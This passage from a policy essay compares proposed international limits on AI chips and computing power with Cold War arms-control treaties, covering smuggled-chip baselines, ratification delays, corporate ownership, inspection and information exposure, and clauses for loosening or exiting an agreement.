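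Counting by owner gives a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, about a fourteenth of what the five largest American owners had. The Chinese figure excludes computing power rented abroad and chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled stock is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the AI computing power China has, but the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

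Smuggled chips would make China's baseline hard to establish, because their owners might not declare them for fear of punishment or seizure. Suppose China has 1 unit and must come down to half a unit. If it left out the third of its stock that was smuggled in, its declared excess would fall from 0.5 to about 0.17, and under the CFE formula it would have to give up only a third as much as it should. A promise not to penalise owners who declared smuggled chips would make the baseline more accurate, but the United States would have to forgive violations of its own law.

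The gap also depends on whether chips or computing power are counted. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips, as the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reported in October 2026 from Epoch AI's data. An equal limit on the number of chips would therefore favour the United States, whose chips are stronger on average, and China would do better under a limit measured in H100-equivalents.

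Even with honest declarations, a common ceiling of half a unit would require the United States to give up 93 percent of its hardware and China 50 percent. An American government would have to consider the risk very serious to accept that. Parrack argues that the United States can accept a slowdown in frontier AI because its advantage lies more in its stock of chips than in its research lead of a few months. If so, the United States would lose relatively little from a limit on training, but a hardware drawdown to equal ceilings would take away the advantage that made a slowdown acceptable.

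National totals may also overstate the American lead. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies kept competing. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A Chinese project that used every chip in the country would have had only slightly more computing power than OpenAI. The United States might want the right to pool its own chips before it agreed to a low ceiling.

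### Schedules measured in years

The four treaties gave their parties between three and seven years to finish their cuts, and START I set its three ceilings two years apart. Wang puts the American lead in AI models at six to nine months, so the trailing side could overtake the leader within a two-year step if the schedule put the leader at a disadvantage. An AI treaty would need shorter steps, perhaps of a few months, and inspectors who could confirm each one before the next began.

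The wait before a treaty takes effect matters even more. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would nearly double during a wait as short as the INF Treaty's, grow 2.7-fold during one as long as New START's, and grow more than sevenfold during one as long as the CFE Treaty's, which was 20 months. Even at 2.5-fold a year, it would grow more than fourfold in 20 months.

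Fixed calendar dates would make the delay worse. Suppose two governments sign a treaty when each has 100 units, and promise to cut to 50 within two years of signature. Ratification takes 20 months, as long as the CFE Treaty's parties waited, and the stocks grow 2.5-fold a year until then. Each government would have about 460 units when the treaty took effect, and four months to get rid of 410 of them. START II had a milder form of this problem when its ratification stalled, and the United States and Russia had to postpone its deadlines.

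If the deadlines ran from entry into force, as START I's did, each government would have the full two years but would still face an 89 percent cut. Freezing new deliveries at signature would work better, since each government would then have to remove only 50 units. The CFE Treaty's provisional application is a partial precedent, but an AI freeze would have to start much earlier in the process. It would also need domestic legal authority over companies, which might require approval from the same legislatures that delayed START I and START II.

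### Hardware that companies own

Unlike missiles and tanks, most AI hardware belongs to companies, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the share held by governments and universities had shrunk. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total by Epoch AI's estimate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a warning by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that private companies competing for the lead may give too little weight to national interests.

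Unlike missiles, chips also have paying civilian users. OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve around a billion people and the other half for research and training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. A general cut in chips might therefore miss the activity that worries governments most. If a country had 1,000 chips, with 300 used by frontier developers, and a treaty halved the total, those developers could outbid everyone else and keep all 300, leaving other customers with 200 chips instead of 700. To prevent this, negotiators could add a lower ceiling for chips used in frontier training and research, but inspectors would then have to check how chips were used as well as how many there were.

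Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control has succeeded most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. States gave up chemical weapons more readily than nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are more useful to them, even though nuclear weapons cause far greater suffering. AI chips are valuable to armies and to the rest of the economy, so they are a harder case than either kind of weapon.

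Private ownership does not rule out inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any of the 193 members can request a surprise inspection of another, which cannot refuse. Wasil and colleagues add that the convention's organisation helps members use chemistry for peaceful purposes, and they suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications in the same way. In a drawdown, this might mean guaranteeing hospitals or scientists in countries that had given up chips access to the remaining computing power. The biological weapons treaty is a less encouraging precedent, because the United States rejected a proposed verification method, partly to protect companies' proprietary information.

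Some AI companies might welcome limits that also applied to their rivals. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development but doubted an international agreement was feasible. But slowing development is a smaller sacrifice than scrapping hardware, and a cloud company that rents out chips has less to gain from a slowdown than a developer worried about its own models.

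### Inspection and exposure

Inspections that prove compliance can also expose a state's weaknesses, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is rare. Two rivals can agree only if some level of access reassures one side without endangering the other. Daley (2026) applies the argument to AI in *Proving the Negative*.

Daley places AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology in how hard they are to verify. Silos were relatively easy because satellites could see them without anyone entering a base, while biotechnology is hard because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Data centres are easy to see from outside, but a single cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can bring chips into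 use, which sites do secret work and how a leading company trains its models.

How much an inspection exposes depends on what the treaty limits. A rival can estimate the number of chips in a building from its power supply, so counting them reveals little more, but checking what the chips are doing can reveal much more. Inspections for a hardware drawdown would therefore probably face less resistance than inspections for limits on training or use. This advantage would shrink as the ceilings fell, because inspectors would have to search smaller and less obvious sites for undeclared chips.

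Researchers have responded by trying to design checks that inspectors can use to settle one question while learning as little else as possible. Fujimoto and Benz cite a precedent from the INF Treaty, under which inspectors used a neutron detector to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the legal SS-25. For AI, Scher and Thiergart propose slowing the links between groups of chips, which would require access to cables but not to a company's code.

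The inspected state should be able to check for itself what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, a property Daley calls "filterability". Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that nobody has shown that a whole system of checks could withstand a hostile state.

Better technology may also increase exposure. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with stronger AI. A government that feared this would release less data. Its rival would then become more suspicious and demand more access, which would increase the government's fear of exposure.

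Technical research alone cannot decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from seismology, and Daley treats both as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, so it did not need the inspections. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly cite every imaginable way of hiding chips as proof that verification is impossible.

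A phased schedule could reduce this problem if the parties agreed, when they signed, on the largest hidden stock they would tolerate at each ceiling. Daley recommends joint tests of verification methods before negotiating positions harden. That advice is for an agreement that would only have states declare and monitor large training runs. A drawdown would need stronger assurance, because each side would give up hardware it could not quickly replace.

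### When limits should loosen or end

The START and CFE ceilings fell and then stayed fixed, but governments that limited AI because they did not know how to make it safe might want to raise the ceilings once they did. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none that set criteria for ending the agreement itself. Their exit clauses mainly dealt with states that wanted to leave early. START I would expire after 15 years unless its parties extended it, and it had the same kind of six-month withdrawal clause as the INF Treaty. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had a similar clause but no end date. The Washington Naval Treaty let a party end it after about 14 years, with two years' notice and without giving a reason.

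Finke weighs several conditions for relaxing an AI limit. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it may arrive while the danger remains, and companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to expand. Progress in safety research is a better measure of the danger, but experts disagree about how much would be enough. A period without serious AI accidents would be easier to observe, but somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause one on purpose. A good record under the limits is also weak evidence that AI would be safe without them.

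The recommendation is a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The parties would therefore not need to agree now on what counts as safe. But an extension also needs agreement, so a government that wanted to resume unrestricted development could refuse it. An expiry date would suit a training limit better than a hardware drawdown, because developers could start bigger training runs the day after the agreement ended but would need years to replace most of the chips they had destroyed.

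Finke would let a party leave after extraordinary events on four months' notice. The period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre to house the chips. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at the start would be free to respond when the outsider finished. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice.

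Four months would be enough for members that still had their hardware. Members that had scrapped most of it could not rebuild in that time, and an outsider with a new data centre might overtake them. To guard against this, members could keep a reserve of chips switched off under inspection, but any member could also use its reserve for a breakout.
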